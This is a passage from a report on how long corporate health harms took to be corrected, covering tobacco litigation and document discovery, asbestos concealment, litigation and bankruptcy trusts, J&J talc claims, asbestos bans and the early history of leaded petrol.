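*Fighting Tobacco Smoking* describes a Los Angeles jury's estimate that only one in 28,000 Californians with a disease caused by tobacco ever sues. The jurors multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $28 million. If their estimate was right, a $1 million award to the one person who sues costs the company about $36 for each person harmed, which would give it little financial reason to change its product.

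#### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Liggett and other tobacco companies in New Jersey in 1983, and her family continued the case after her death. For the first time, a court made the industry hand over thousands of pages of confidential papers. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages an American jury had granted in a smoking case. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family eventually dropped the case, so the industry still had not paid any damages.

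In a related case, *Haines v. Liggett*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin read some of the documents that the companies had withheld as confidential legal communications. He found preliminary evidence of fraud and wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". An appeals court vacated his decision on procedural grounds and assigned the case to another judge because of remarks like this one. In 1993, after ten years of litigation, the smokers' law firm asked to withdraw because of the cost.

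Litigation had produced some evidence by then, but fear of it had made the companies more secretive. In 1976 the BAT scientist S.J. Green wrote that legal considerations dominated the companies' public position, because they hoped that denying the link between smoking and disease in general would protect them in individual cases. A 1980 BAT paper recommended admitting that smoking could cause fatal disease and was addictive, but the proposal apparently failed because of the American legal position.

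Fear of lawsuits also affected the companies' research. Reynolds opened an animal research unit in 1967, and its early results showed emphysema, a destructive lung disease, in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 the company closed the unit and dismissed 26 scientists. It gave business reasons, but a BAT memorandum from the time describes a tacit agreement among the American companies not to do this kind of research in-house, and a complaint from the president of Philip Morris to his counterpart at Reynolds. A court-appointed official who later reviewed the evidence found that the companies had not rebutted the inference of an agreement. The threat of damages can therefore discourage a company from finding out what its product does, which delays both the start and the end of the correction lag.

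### How the documents came out

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of documents from the company and its British affiliates. That same year, Congressman Henry Waxman held hearings on the industry, and David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), made further disclosures. In 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to analyses of the documents, which its editors called "massive, detailed, and damning evidence" of the industry's tactics.

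The leak was tiny beside what the courts later extracted. Walburn gives approximate page counts for each period:

| Period | Source of the documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Suits by individual smokers | Virtually none |
| 1980s | Cipollone and other personal injury suits | 1,700,000 |
| 1994 | Merrell Williams's leak | 4,000 |
| 1994 to 1998 | Minnesota's suit | 35,000,000 |

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not easily defend themselves by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the state was not a smoker. Since the suit covered thousands of patients, the state could also use statistics about the group instead of tracing each patient's illness to cigarettes. And a law firm backed by a state and a large insurer could withstand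 the long, expensive litigation that had defeated lawyers for individual smokers.

Minnesota refused the industry's offer to give it only the documents produced in earlier cases, although many lawyers thought in 1994 that the New Jersey papers and the leak had already revealed everything important. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, eventually produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million.

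#### Finding the documents

A company can comply with discovery in ways that make the documents it hands over almost useless. Walburn recalls receiving thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The companies' lawyers also claimed not to understand terms such as "addictive" and "smoking and health" in Minnesota's requests.

The court estimated that five lawyers reading one page a minute, twelve hours a day and five days a week, would need nine years to get through nine million pages, and the final total was nearly four times larger. Minnesota's lawyers therefore sought the indexes that the companies' lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. The companies objected that the indexes were work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation and can usually keep private. The judge ordered them to hand over only neutral details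 such as dates, authors, recipients and titles. Minnesota received these in 1996, after 16 months, eight court orders and an unsuccessful appeal to the US Supreme Court.

Philip Morris kept some papers abroad. It did much of its biological research at a laboratory in Cologne. In a handwritten note, Thomas Osdene, a former director of research, gave instructions to ship all documents there and promised to destroy any important letters that colleagues sent to his home. When questioned about the note in 1997, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The Minnesota court ruled that Philip Morris could not withhold papers from discovery by keeping them with a foreign affiliate.

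#### Breaking privilege

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents on grounds of privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice, but it does not protect a scientific finding merely because someone sent it to a lawyer. Reynolds nevertheless claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by the scientist Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. Colby testified that his analysis was "channeled through the lawyers".

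The Council for Tobacco Research had a similar arrangement. Its scientific director reviewed certain projects that the industry's lawyers had proposed. The council funded the ones he liked as special projects, and the lawyers could fund the others themselves and claim that the results were privileged.

Minnesota argued that even genuine legal communications had lost their protection under the crime-fraud exception, which applies when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or continue a fraud. The state had to present preliminary evidence of a fraud, then show that the disputed communications had furthered or were closely related to it. As evidence, it compared the companies' public assurances since 1954 with their private papers. In one 1972 paper, a Tobacco Institute official described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

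The companies complained that Minnesota had picked only incriminating papers. That is a reasonable worry, because the state's lawyers assembled the collection, and those lawyers, Ciresi and colleagues, are not neutral historians. But the companies had the best access to their own files, and the special master, whom the judge had appointed to review the claims, noted that they had offered nothing from those files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

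The judge calculated that one person, spending five minutes on each document, would need more than six years to check them all, so he grouped them by subject. The special master examined samples and heard arguments about each group, then recommended releasing four categories, mostly on scientific research and public statements about health. These held about 39,000 documents, roughly a sixth of the total. The companies appealed up to the US Supreme Court, which refused to intervene on 6 April 1998. Jurors began to see the papers eight days later, as McCallum (1998) reported from the trial in *First of 39-thousand secret tobacco documents*.

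Some of the documents suggested worse conduct than the evidence established. In one, Reynolds's research department described how it could "invalidate" reports and remove them from its files if this became necessary to defend lawsuits. The plan was damaging in itself, but according to Minnesota Daily's *documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*, nothing presented in court that day suggested that the companies had removed any reports.

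#### Settlements and archives

Minnesota settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million over five. The companies accepted court orders not to misrepresent the facts or target children, and agreed to keep document depositories open in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. That November, in the Master Settlement Agreement, the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The manufacturers also had to put their documents online and keep adding to the collection until 2010, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*.

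The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) now runs the main online archive of the documents. UCSF's *Tobacco Collections* include the papers that Minnesota's lawyers selected for the trial, and lawyers in many later cases have reused them. Public access removed one of the industry's best defences, because new plaintiffs no longer have to pay to find the same evidence.

Researchers have also found evidence in the archive of conduct that nobody was suing over. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how Lee and Collin compared BAT's own sales figures for China with official import records. The gap suggested large-scale smuggling, which BAT's staff called "transit" trade.

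The archive is incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that the companies still withhold some important documents as privileged or confidential. Japan Tobacco did not join the 1998 agreement, so it never had to disclose its files on the same terms.

### Did the documents make people smoke less?

By 1990, cigarette consumption per American adult had fallen about a third from its 1963 peak, and by 1998 it had fallen by about half. Most of this decline happened before Minnesota's lawyers saw the privileged papers, so legal discovery cannot explain it.

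Other causes fit the timing better. In 1977 the health economist Kenneth Warner estimated that single events such as the 1964 report temporarily cut annual consumption by only 4% to 5%. He thought years of publicity and related policies had a much larger cumulative effect, and that without them Americans would have smoked 20% to 30% more in 1975. That estimate depends on how well his model projected the trend from before the campaign.

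Smoke-free workplaces came later. In 2002, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies and found that a complete workplace ban lowered the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Those who continued smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of the difference may be because bans are easier to adopt in workplaces with few smokers.

Taxes reduce smoking by raising the price, and most studies in rich countries find that a 10% rise cuts consumption by roughly 4%. The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed the 1998 settlement. If a pack cost about $2.20 beforehand, that was a rise of around 20%, which, by the same estimate, would cut consumption by about 8%. That would be a good result for many health programmes, but it is small compared with the halving that had already happened.

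Even this 8% is only partly due to the documents. The industry had agreed to a proposed national settlement in June 1997 and had settled with Mississippi, Florida and Texas before the Minnesota trial ended, so it was willing to pay large sums before it lost the fight over the 39,000 privileged papers. The earlier leak and the millions of pages Minnesota had obtained by then could still have influenced those decisions, and other states used copies of Minnesota's selection. But the companies also faced claims for medical costs from dozens of states at once, and might have settled to limit that risk whatever the papers contained.

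The documents may have had more effect on regulation, though this is hard to measure. Evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels supported the FDA's 1996 attempt to regulate cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority to do so, and Congress granted it that authority in 2009.

The Master Settlement Agreement did not require the states to spend the money on reducing smoking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that between 2000 and 2005 states allotted about 3.5% of their payments to tobacco control and far more to covering budget shortfalls. The payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, so a state that persuades its residents to stop smoking loses revenue.

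The settlement did not get the companies to admit wrongdoing, either. The federal government had to sue separately, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them surrender their past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrective statements instead. The companies fought over the wording, and the statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017, when most Americans probably already knew that smoking kills.

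About one American adult in ten still smokes cigarettes, down from more than four in ten in 1965. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year by the usual official estimate, and the World Health Organization puts tobacco deaths worldwide at more than seven million a year. As with asbestos, many of today's deaths come from exposure decades ago.

### The four dates

For lung cancer, the first internal knowledge dates from 1953, when Teague's survey reached Reynolds's law department. Public evidence had appeared by 1950, or earlier if the pre-war German studies count, so this report's rule puts the period of secrecy at zero, even though the companies hid so much. The best candidate for the event that forced correction is the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Congress then passed a law on warning labels in 1965, but the warnings were not an effective remedy in themselves. Consumption had fallen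 by a third around 1990 and by half around 1998, and either drop could count as substantial. The lag from 1953 is therefore 37 to 45 years, made up of 11 years of contest and 26 to 34 years of repair.

These dates apply only to the United States. Much of the world started smoking heavily later, and some countries have not yet seen the full rise in lung cancer that follows.

The dates are different for the companies' denial that nicotine is addictive. Yeaman's memo shows internal knowledge in 1963 or earlier, and the Surgeon General publicly declared nicotine addictive in 1988. Doctors had written about nicotine craving before then, so secrecy lasted at most 25 years. The case that legal discovery forced the correction is much stronger here, because the evidence of what the companies knew was in their own files. The Minnesota litigation, which ended in 1998 with a court order against misrepresentation,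 probably forced it. The lag from internal knowledge to remedy was at least 35 years if that order counts as the remedy, or at least 54 if the remedy was the companies' own public correction in 2017.

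## Why did correction take so long for asbestos?

Asbestos took about as long to correct as tobacco, even though asbestos workers began winning in court long before smokers did. Most of the delay came before 1973, when the family of an insulation worker won the leading American case. By then Johns-Manville, the industry's largest company, had known for 40 years that asbestos dust could scar workers' lungs. Most of those workers did not know, and for much of that time the law gave them no practical way to sue. By 1982, lawsuits had pushed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy.

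### The published record and the companies' files

Doctors and factory inspectors published much of the evidence as they found it, while the companies discussed the same diseases in private.

| Year | Published | Inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane reports injuries from asbestos dust | |
| 1930 | Merewether and Price find asbestosis in 66% of British workers with 20 or more years in the trade | |
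| 1933 | | Johns-Manville's board settles 11 asbestosis lawsuits |
| 1935 | Two American doctors report lung cancer in a man with asbestosis | Two company officers write to each other about limiting publicity |
| 1943 | Germany starts compensating asbestos workers for lung cancer | A laboratory tells Johns-Manville about tumours in mice |
| 1949 | A British inspector reports lung cancer in 13% of autopsies on people with asbestosis | A Johns-Manville doctor explains why workers do not know their X-ray results |
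| 1955 | Doll finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk in long-serving workers | |
| 1960 | Wagner traces asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 mesothelioma patients | |
| 1964 | Selikoff finds asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with 20 or more years of exposure | |

Most of the published findings appear in Gee and Greenberg. The 1949 autopsy figure comes from *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture on how doctors traced cancers to their causes. The lecture also reports that only 1.3% of autopsies on people with silicosis, another dust disease, found lung cancer, so scarring alone was unlikely to explain the cancers. None of this work depended on leaked papers. When a manufacturer refused to show Selikoff its records, he used trade union records.

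Johns-Manville knew about asbestosis by 1933, when its directors settled 11 lawsuits on condition that the workers' lawyer bring no more. In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on the disease. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she wrote, according to a 1978 press report that Common Dreams (2024) reposted. Simpson then told Vandiver Brown, an attorney at Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown replied that minimum publicity served their interests best.

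In the longer extract from his letter in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a claimants' law firm's collection of company correspondence, Simpson mentions a number of British articles on asbestosis. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (Egilman, Bird and Lee, 2014) therefore overstates the delay for asbestosis when it says the hazard became public several decades after the industry knew of it. Although the disease was already public, the companies could still keep it out of a magazine that their American customers read.

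The asbestos companies had evidence on cancer that outsiders lacked. In 1936 nine of them agreed to fund dust experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. The contract made the results their property and let them decide whether to publish, according to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast linked to a law firm that represents claimants. In February 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported that 9 of 11 mice exposed to asbestos had malignant tumours, compared with about 19% of the control mice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, chance would produce a result that extreme about once in 80,000 experiments. But they may not have been alike, and Gardner recommended leaving cancer out of the report. He sought funding for a better experiment but did not get it, and he died in 1946.

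The companies received the laboratory's full report in the autumn of 1948. Keasbey & Mattison, another manufacturer, thanked Brown for a copy in a confidential letter, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), and accepted an invitation to meet in the Johns-Manville boardroom. The sponsors then had the references to cancer removed, and the version published in 1951 did not mention tumours.

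*The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concludes that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed evidence that asbestos caused cancer. The evidence was weak. *Asbestos: $cience for $ale*, an article in *Science for the People*, says NIOSH later judged the Saranac animal studies useless for setting an exposure limit. But even weak evidence of cancer was a reason to fund a better experiment, and deleting it from the report made that experiment less likely.

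In a 1949 document, Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville physician in Canada, described men whose X-rays showed asbestosis but who could still work. The company had not told them about the disease. Smith wrote that a man who felt well should not be told, so that he could "live and work in peace" and the company could benefit from his experience. Smith later testified that he had asked for a warning label in the early 1950s and that the company had refused. Johns-Manville first put warnings on its insulation in 1964.

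### What could the companies have known?

In court, manufacturers relied on the "state of the art" defence, which holds that a company has no duty to warn about a risk that nobody could have discovered with the science of the time. American courts disagreed about whether to allow it. In July 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected it in strict liability cases against asbestos companies, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of unknown risks. California's highest court accepted it in 1991 in a case brought by a former shipyard worker. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the judges' view that strict liability was never meant to turn a manufacturer into an insurer.

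Historians have also disagreed about whether the response to asbestos was reasonable given what was known at the time. Peter Bartrip, who wrote about the company Turner & Newall and the British regulations of 1931, argues that the regulations were reasonable by that standard and that critics rely too much on hindsight. Barry Castleman's *Asbestos: Medical and Legal Aspects* collects the early medical literature to show how much a company could have known if it had looked. Geoffrey Tweedale, who worked through Turner & Newall's archive, found that the company knew a great deal and did too little.

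Bartrip's argument is more convincing for some diseases than for others. Until 1960, a company could plausibly claim not to know that asbestos caused mesothelioma. It could perhaps claim the same about lung cancer until Merewether's figures in 1949, unless it had seen the Saranac results. After 1930, it could no longer plausibly claim ignorance of asbestosis in factories.

The evidence on insulation workers was less clear. American doctors had reported asbestosis among them by 1934, but a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp* (1973), 95% of the workers surveyed had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for most cases to appear. A manufacturer could have found the result reassuring in 1945, although the survey report warned that the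 findings did not cover long exposure.

Not knowing that asbestos caused cancer also explains less of the delay than it seems to, because better ventilation to prevent asbestosis would have prevented many of the cancers too.

Another defence was that society needed asbestos, which may have been true for warships. In a 2012 case, the California Supreme Court noted that the Navy required asbestos insulation on its warships, that a 1942 federal order conserved asbestos for the war, and that the claimants' own expert saw no acceptable substitute until at least the late 1960s. But many American oil refineries were using mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s, and Gee and Greenberg say that asbestos cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes.

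### Borel and the Simpson papers

State compensation schemes were one reason lawsuits came so late. They paid injured workers modest fixed benefits, where they covered asbestosis at all, and in return barred them from suing their employers. A worker could sue the company that supplied the asbestos, but he generally had to prove the company was negligent. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed strict liability. Under this rule, the seller of an unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the seller took care. Courts in many states adopted the rule.

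Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he used to blow dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues thought it dissolved in the lungs. He died of mesothelioma before the trial. The jury awarded about $79,000, and in 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict.

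The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to follow the scientific literature, test their products and warn the people who used them. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a summary in an environmental law journal, the defendants had done no testing and had ignored findings that had been public for more than 30 years. Because each exposure adds to the damage, nobody could say which manufacturer's dust had made Borel ill, so the court let the jury hold every manufacturer that had contributed substantially liable for the whole injury.

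Borel's lawyers won without the private letters, because under this rule they only had to show that a manufacturer should have known. Simpson's correspondence came to light in 1977. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* puts the collection at about 6,000 documents. The correspondence gave other claimants evidence that the companies actually had known, which they needed for punitive damages. Courts award these on top of compensation to punish a defendant that knowingly or recklessly disregarded people's safety.

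Juries imposed punitive damages on Johns-Manville in about ten cases in 1981 and 1982, averaging about $600,000. The company faced about 16,500 lawsuits at the time and had a net worth of about $1.1 billion. If one in ten of those claimants had won the average award, the punitive damages alone would have totaled $990 million, and insurers often refuse to cover them. Discovery therefore affected how much the companies paid more than whether they lost.

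### How a bankruptcy trust works

Manville, as the company then called itself, filed for bankruptcy on 26 August 1982 while it was still profitable. Its consultants had estimated future claims at about $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth, so whether it was solvent depended on how one counted people who had not yet fallen ill. Its lawyers and the court had to improvise a way to treat those people fairly. Congress wrote a version of their solution into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. The procedure now works as follows:

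1. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it. American law does not require it to be insolvent.
2. Experts estimate the claims still to come. They forecast how many people will fall ill each year, multiply by the share who will claim and by the average payment, and convert the total into today's money.
3. The court appoints a representative for future claimants, who cannot vote or negotiate because they do not yet know they will be ill.
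4. Current claimants vote on the plan, which needs the support of at least 75% of those voting.
5. The company gives a trust money, insurance rights and shares, or the right to take control of the company in certain circumstances.
6. The court issues a channelling injunction. This order sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust and stops claimants from suing the reorganized company.

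The trust rarely has enough money to pay every claim in full, so it pays each claimant the same percentage of the standard value for their disease. To set the percentage, it divides its assets by the total standard value of all the claims it expects.

When an asbestos trust underestimates future claims, it mostly hurts the people who fall ill last. Suppose a trust has $1 billion, earns no investment income, and expects 40,000 claims worth an average of $100,000, or $4 billion altogether. It pays 25% of each claim's value, so someone whose mesothelioma has a standard value of $200,000 receives $50,000. After 20,000 claims, the trust has spent $500 million. It then learns that 60,000 more people will claim, rather than 20,000. The remaining $500 million has to cover $6 billion of claims, so the percentage falls to 8.3%, and the next person with the same cancer receives about $16,700.

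The Manville trust opened in 1988 and at first paid claims in full, but far more people claimed than its planners had forecast, and within two years it had almost run out of cash. When regular payments resumed in 1995, it paid 10% of each claim's value, which it cut to 5% in 2001. Its 2002 rules gave mesothelioma a standard value of $350,000, so at 5% a claimant received $17,500. If a lawyer took a quarter, $13,125 was left. People exposed to several companies' products can claim from several trusts, and many do.

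### How much reached the claimants

RAND, an American research institute, published the most complete account of the costs of asbestos litigation in 2005. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, and companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion. Of every $100 spent, about $31 went to the companies' own legal costs and $27 to the claimants' lawyers and expenses. The claimants kept the remaining $42, an average of roughly $40,000 each.

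Claims varied widely around the average. Most claimants did not have cancer, and some had scarring that barely affected their breathing. Paying them early used up money that people with mesothelioma needed later, and trusts have since tightened their medical criteria.

Defendants also complain of unreliable evidence. *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, a post on the defence lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, argues that Selikoff was wrong on many issues and had more authority than his evidence justified. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge found that some claimants suing Garlock, a gasket maker, had withheld evidence of their exposure to other companies' products. He put Garlock's liability at $125 million, while the claimants' side had asked for more than $1 billion. These are good reasons to check claims carefully, but not to doubt that asbestos causes the main diseases attributed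 to it.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc claims

More recently, solvent companies have tried to use bankruptcy without filing themselves. A company uses Texas law to split in two and puts its liabilities into one half, which then files for bankruptcy while the profitable business stays outside. Critics call this the "Texas two-step".

From 2021, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried to use a new subsidiary's bankruptcy to resolve claims that its talc products contained asbestos and caused cancer, which it denies. A federal appeals court threw out the first filing because the subsidiary could draw on J&J's money and was not in financial distress. A second filing also failed. In the third, J&J reported that 83% of claimants supported a plan worth about $8 billion, but the bankruptcy court refused to approve it on 31 March 2025, as Nation Thailand's *J&J proposes US$5.5bn settlement for ovarian talc claims*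 (2026) recounts.

In July 2026 J&J offered to settle about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims for $5.5 billion without a bankruptcy, or about $72,000 per claim before legal fees. The total could rise. The offer takes effect only if claimants representing at least 95% of the remaining claims accept. Unlike a section 524(g) trust, it leaves future claimants free to sue. It does not cover mesothelioma claims. J&J says it has resolved about 95% of those, but *$5.5B Talc Settlement Offer May End Baby Powder Lawsuits* (Rodgers, 2026) reports that people are still filing new ones.

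The ovarian cancer claims are hard to prove. On 22 July, a few days before the offer, a magistrate judge ordered the claimants to explain why the court should not dismiss their cases for lack of evidence that talc caused each woman's cancer. J&J had already stopped selling talc-based baby powder, in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. As with asbestos, the fall in exposure and the payment of compensation happened years apart.

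### When exposure fell, and what the bans did

American asbestos consumption peaked at about 803,000 tonnes in 1973, according to the US Geological Survey. It was less than half that by 1980 and had fallen more than 90% by 1989. Most of the decline therefore came before any general ban, and more than half came before Manville's bankruptcy.

Asbestos use peaked around the time of the Borel ruling, but lawsuits were still few in the mid-1970s. The early decline was probably due more to OSHA's first asbestos limits in 1971 and 1972, restrictions on spraying asbestos in buildings, and a recession in construction. Lawsuits multiplied in the late 1970s, when substitutes were available for most uses. Manufacturers then had to weigh the low price of asbestos against the cost of future claims, so litigation explains the later decline better than the early one.

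In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products by 1997. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided Borel, struck down most of it. The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the judges found that it had not properly considered anything short of a ban. They also objected to spending $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives, or $30 million to $40 million for each. The agency replied that it had not been able to quantify all the benefits. Some bans survived, including one on new uses, but companies could continue many existing uses.

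Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still in commercial use in the United States. Eight plants that made chlorine with asbestos diaphragms were among the main remaining users, and they had at least five years to stop using asbestos. Some phase-outs run for up to 12 years (Rodgers, 2026, *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*).

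The rule has survived so far. In June 2025 the EPA said it would spend about 30 months reconsidering whether the ban went too far, according to The Independent's *EPA will revisit Biden-era ban on the last type of asbestos* (2025). It dropped that plan the next month after an outcry, the Star Tribune reported in *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*. Industry groups, trade unions and campaigners had all challenged the rule in court. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without deciding whether the rule was lawful, because none of the challengers had shown that it injured them. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent.

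In 1972 Sweden's Communist Party proposed an asbestos ban in parliament. The motion failed, but it led the government, employers and unions to map where the country used asbestos. *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* (Westerholm, Remaéus and Svartengren, 2017) traces the process from that motion to a near-total ban. The Netherlands banned asbestos later, in 1993. A Dutch study cited by Gee and Greenberg estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 people expected to fall ill between 1969 and 2030.

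Producers also tried to stop bans abroad. Canada, then a major exporter, challenged France's 1997 ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The appeal judges ruled in 2001 that a government may base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists, and that France did not have to accept "controlled use" as an alternative. According to Kazan-Allen in *The Precautionary Principle*, when Chile was preparing a ban, Canada's prime minister telephoned the Chilean president to ask him not to sign it. Canada did not ban asbestos until 2018.

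The world still produces more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, mostly in Russia, Kazakhstan and China, and India is among the largest buyers. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* (2021) argues that an industry campaign promoting "safe use" has prevented bans in several countries. Even a ban does not remove asbestos already in place. *Health, Work, Invisibilities and Collective Resistance in an Asbestos-Exposed Territory* (Felix and Guimaraes, 2026) found that people in one Brazilian town were still breathing asbestos at work, at home and outdoors after the national ban.

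### The four dates

Asbestosis in the United States took 47 years to correct. The count starts with the first internal knowledge of the harm, in 1933, when Johns-Manville's board settled lawsuits over the disease. Public evidence had existed since 1898, so none of the delay counts as secrecy. The correction may have been forced by Selikoff's 1964 findings, which influenced OSHA's first limits, or by the 1973 Borel ruling. The harm was therefore contested for 31 to 40 years before the correction was forced. An effective remedy took another 7 to 16 years, until 1980, when asbestos consumption had fallen by more than half.

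For lung cancer, the lag was 37 years, from Gardner's report in 1943 to 1980. The period of secrecy again counts as zero years because doctors had published a case in 1935, although the companies were hiding stronger evidence. For mesothelioma, the lag was at most about 20 years, because these records don't show that any company knew of the link before Wagner published it.

In Britain, Turner Brothers had reason to know about asbestosis by 1924, when an inquest examined the death of Nellie Kershaw, one of its workers. Asbestos exposure in Britain fell rapidly during the 1970s, a lag of about 50 years.

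## When did independent scientists and regulators force correction?

Courts did much to expose the tobacco and asbestos companies. Independent scientists and government regulators played a larger part with leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS, where the lags before correction were about 58, 15 and 45 years respectively. Much of the difference seems to come from who could measure the harm. Companies funded nearly all the research on leaded petrol for 40 years and withheld their early findings on PFAS, but they never controlled research on the ozone layer.

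### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature ignition of petrol. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter on leaded petrol, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of GM's board whether the company had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have no detectable lead.

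GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners created to make the additive, could review drafts of the results before publication.

In October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. Workers at one of them, run by DuPont, called it "the house of butterflies" because they hallucinated insects. New York State banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests the day after the fifth Bayway death. It reported no danger to the public, but critics objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time.

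In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington that lasted less than seven hours. The industry blamed the deaths on careless workers and argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Its opponents replied that the companies should have to prove the petrol safe first. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on lead, pointed out that a company could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

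Ethyl suspended sales while a government committee investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but some of those studied had stored lead in their bodies. The committee warned that longer exposure might make people ill. It urged the Public Health Service to continue the research with public money, but the service never did.

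#### Kehoe's control of the research

Ethyl, DuPont and GM gave $130,000 to set up a laboratory in Cincinnati under Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who had spoken first for the industry at the conference. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with other men in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was natural and therefore harmless at ordinary levels. When critics objected that both groups had probably breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in their bodies too and took this as confirmation.

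A study that compares two groups that were both exposed to lead can miss most of the damage. A much later analysis of seven groups of children found that IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by considerably less between 10 and 20. Comparing children at 10 with children at 20 would have missed the larger effect.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, exposed Kehoe's error. To work out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, Patterson had to keep stray lead out of his samples. He then measured lead in ocean fish, ancient remains and Greenland ice. He and his colleagues found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1965 he argued in a medical journal that typical lead levels were far from natural. Kehoe reviewed the manuscript and recommended publication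 so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own contract with him.

#### How much was due to catalytic converters?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants. GM announced that year that it would fit catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins by poisoning their platinum. It had sold Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a financial reason to defend the additive. The EPA required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel for the new cars. In December 1973 it also ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol, this time to protect health.

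Ethyl and DuPont sued to block the EPA's rule limiting lead in gasoline. An industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, about 33 times the EPA's estimate. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the perceived harm and, ideally, prevent it.

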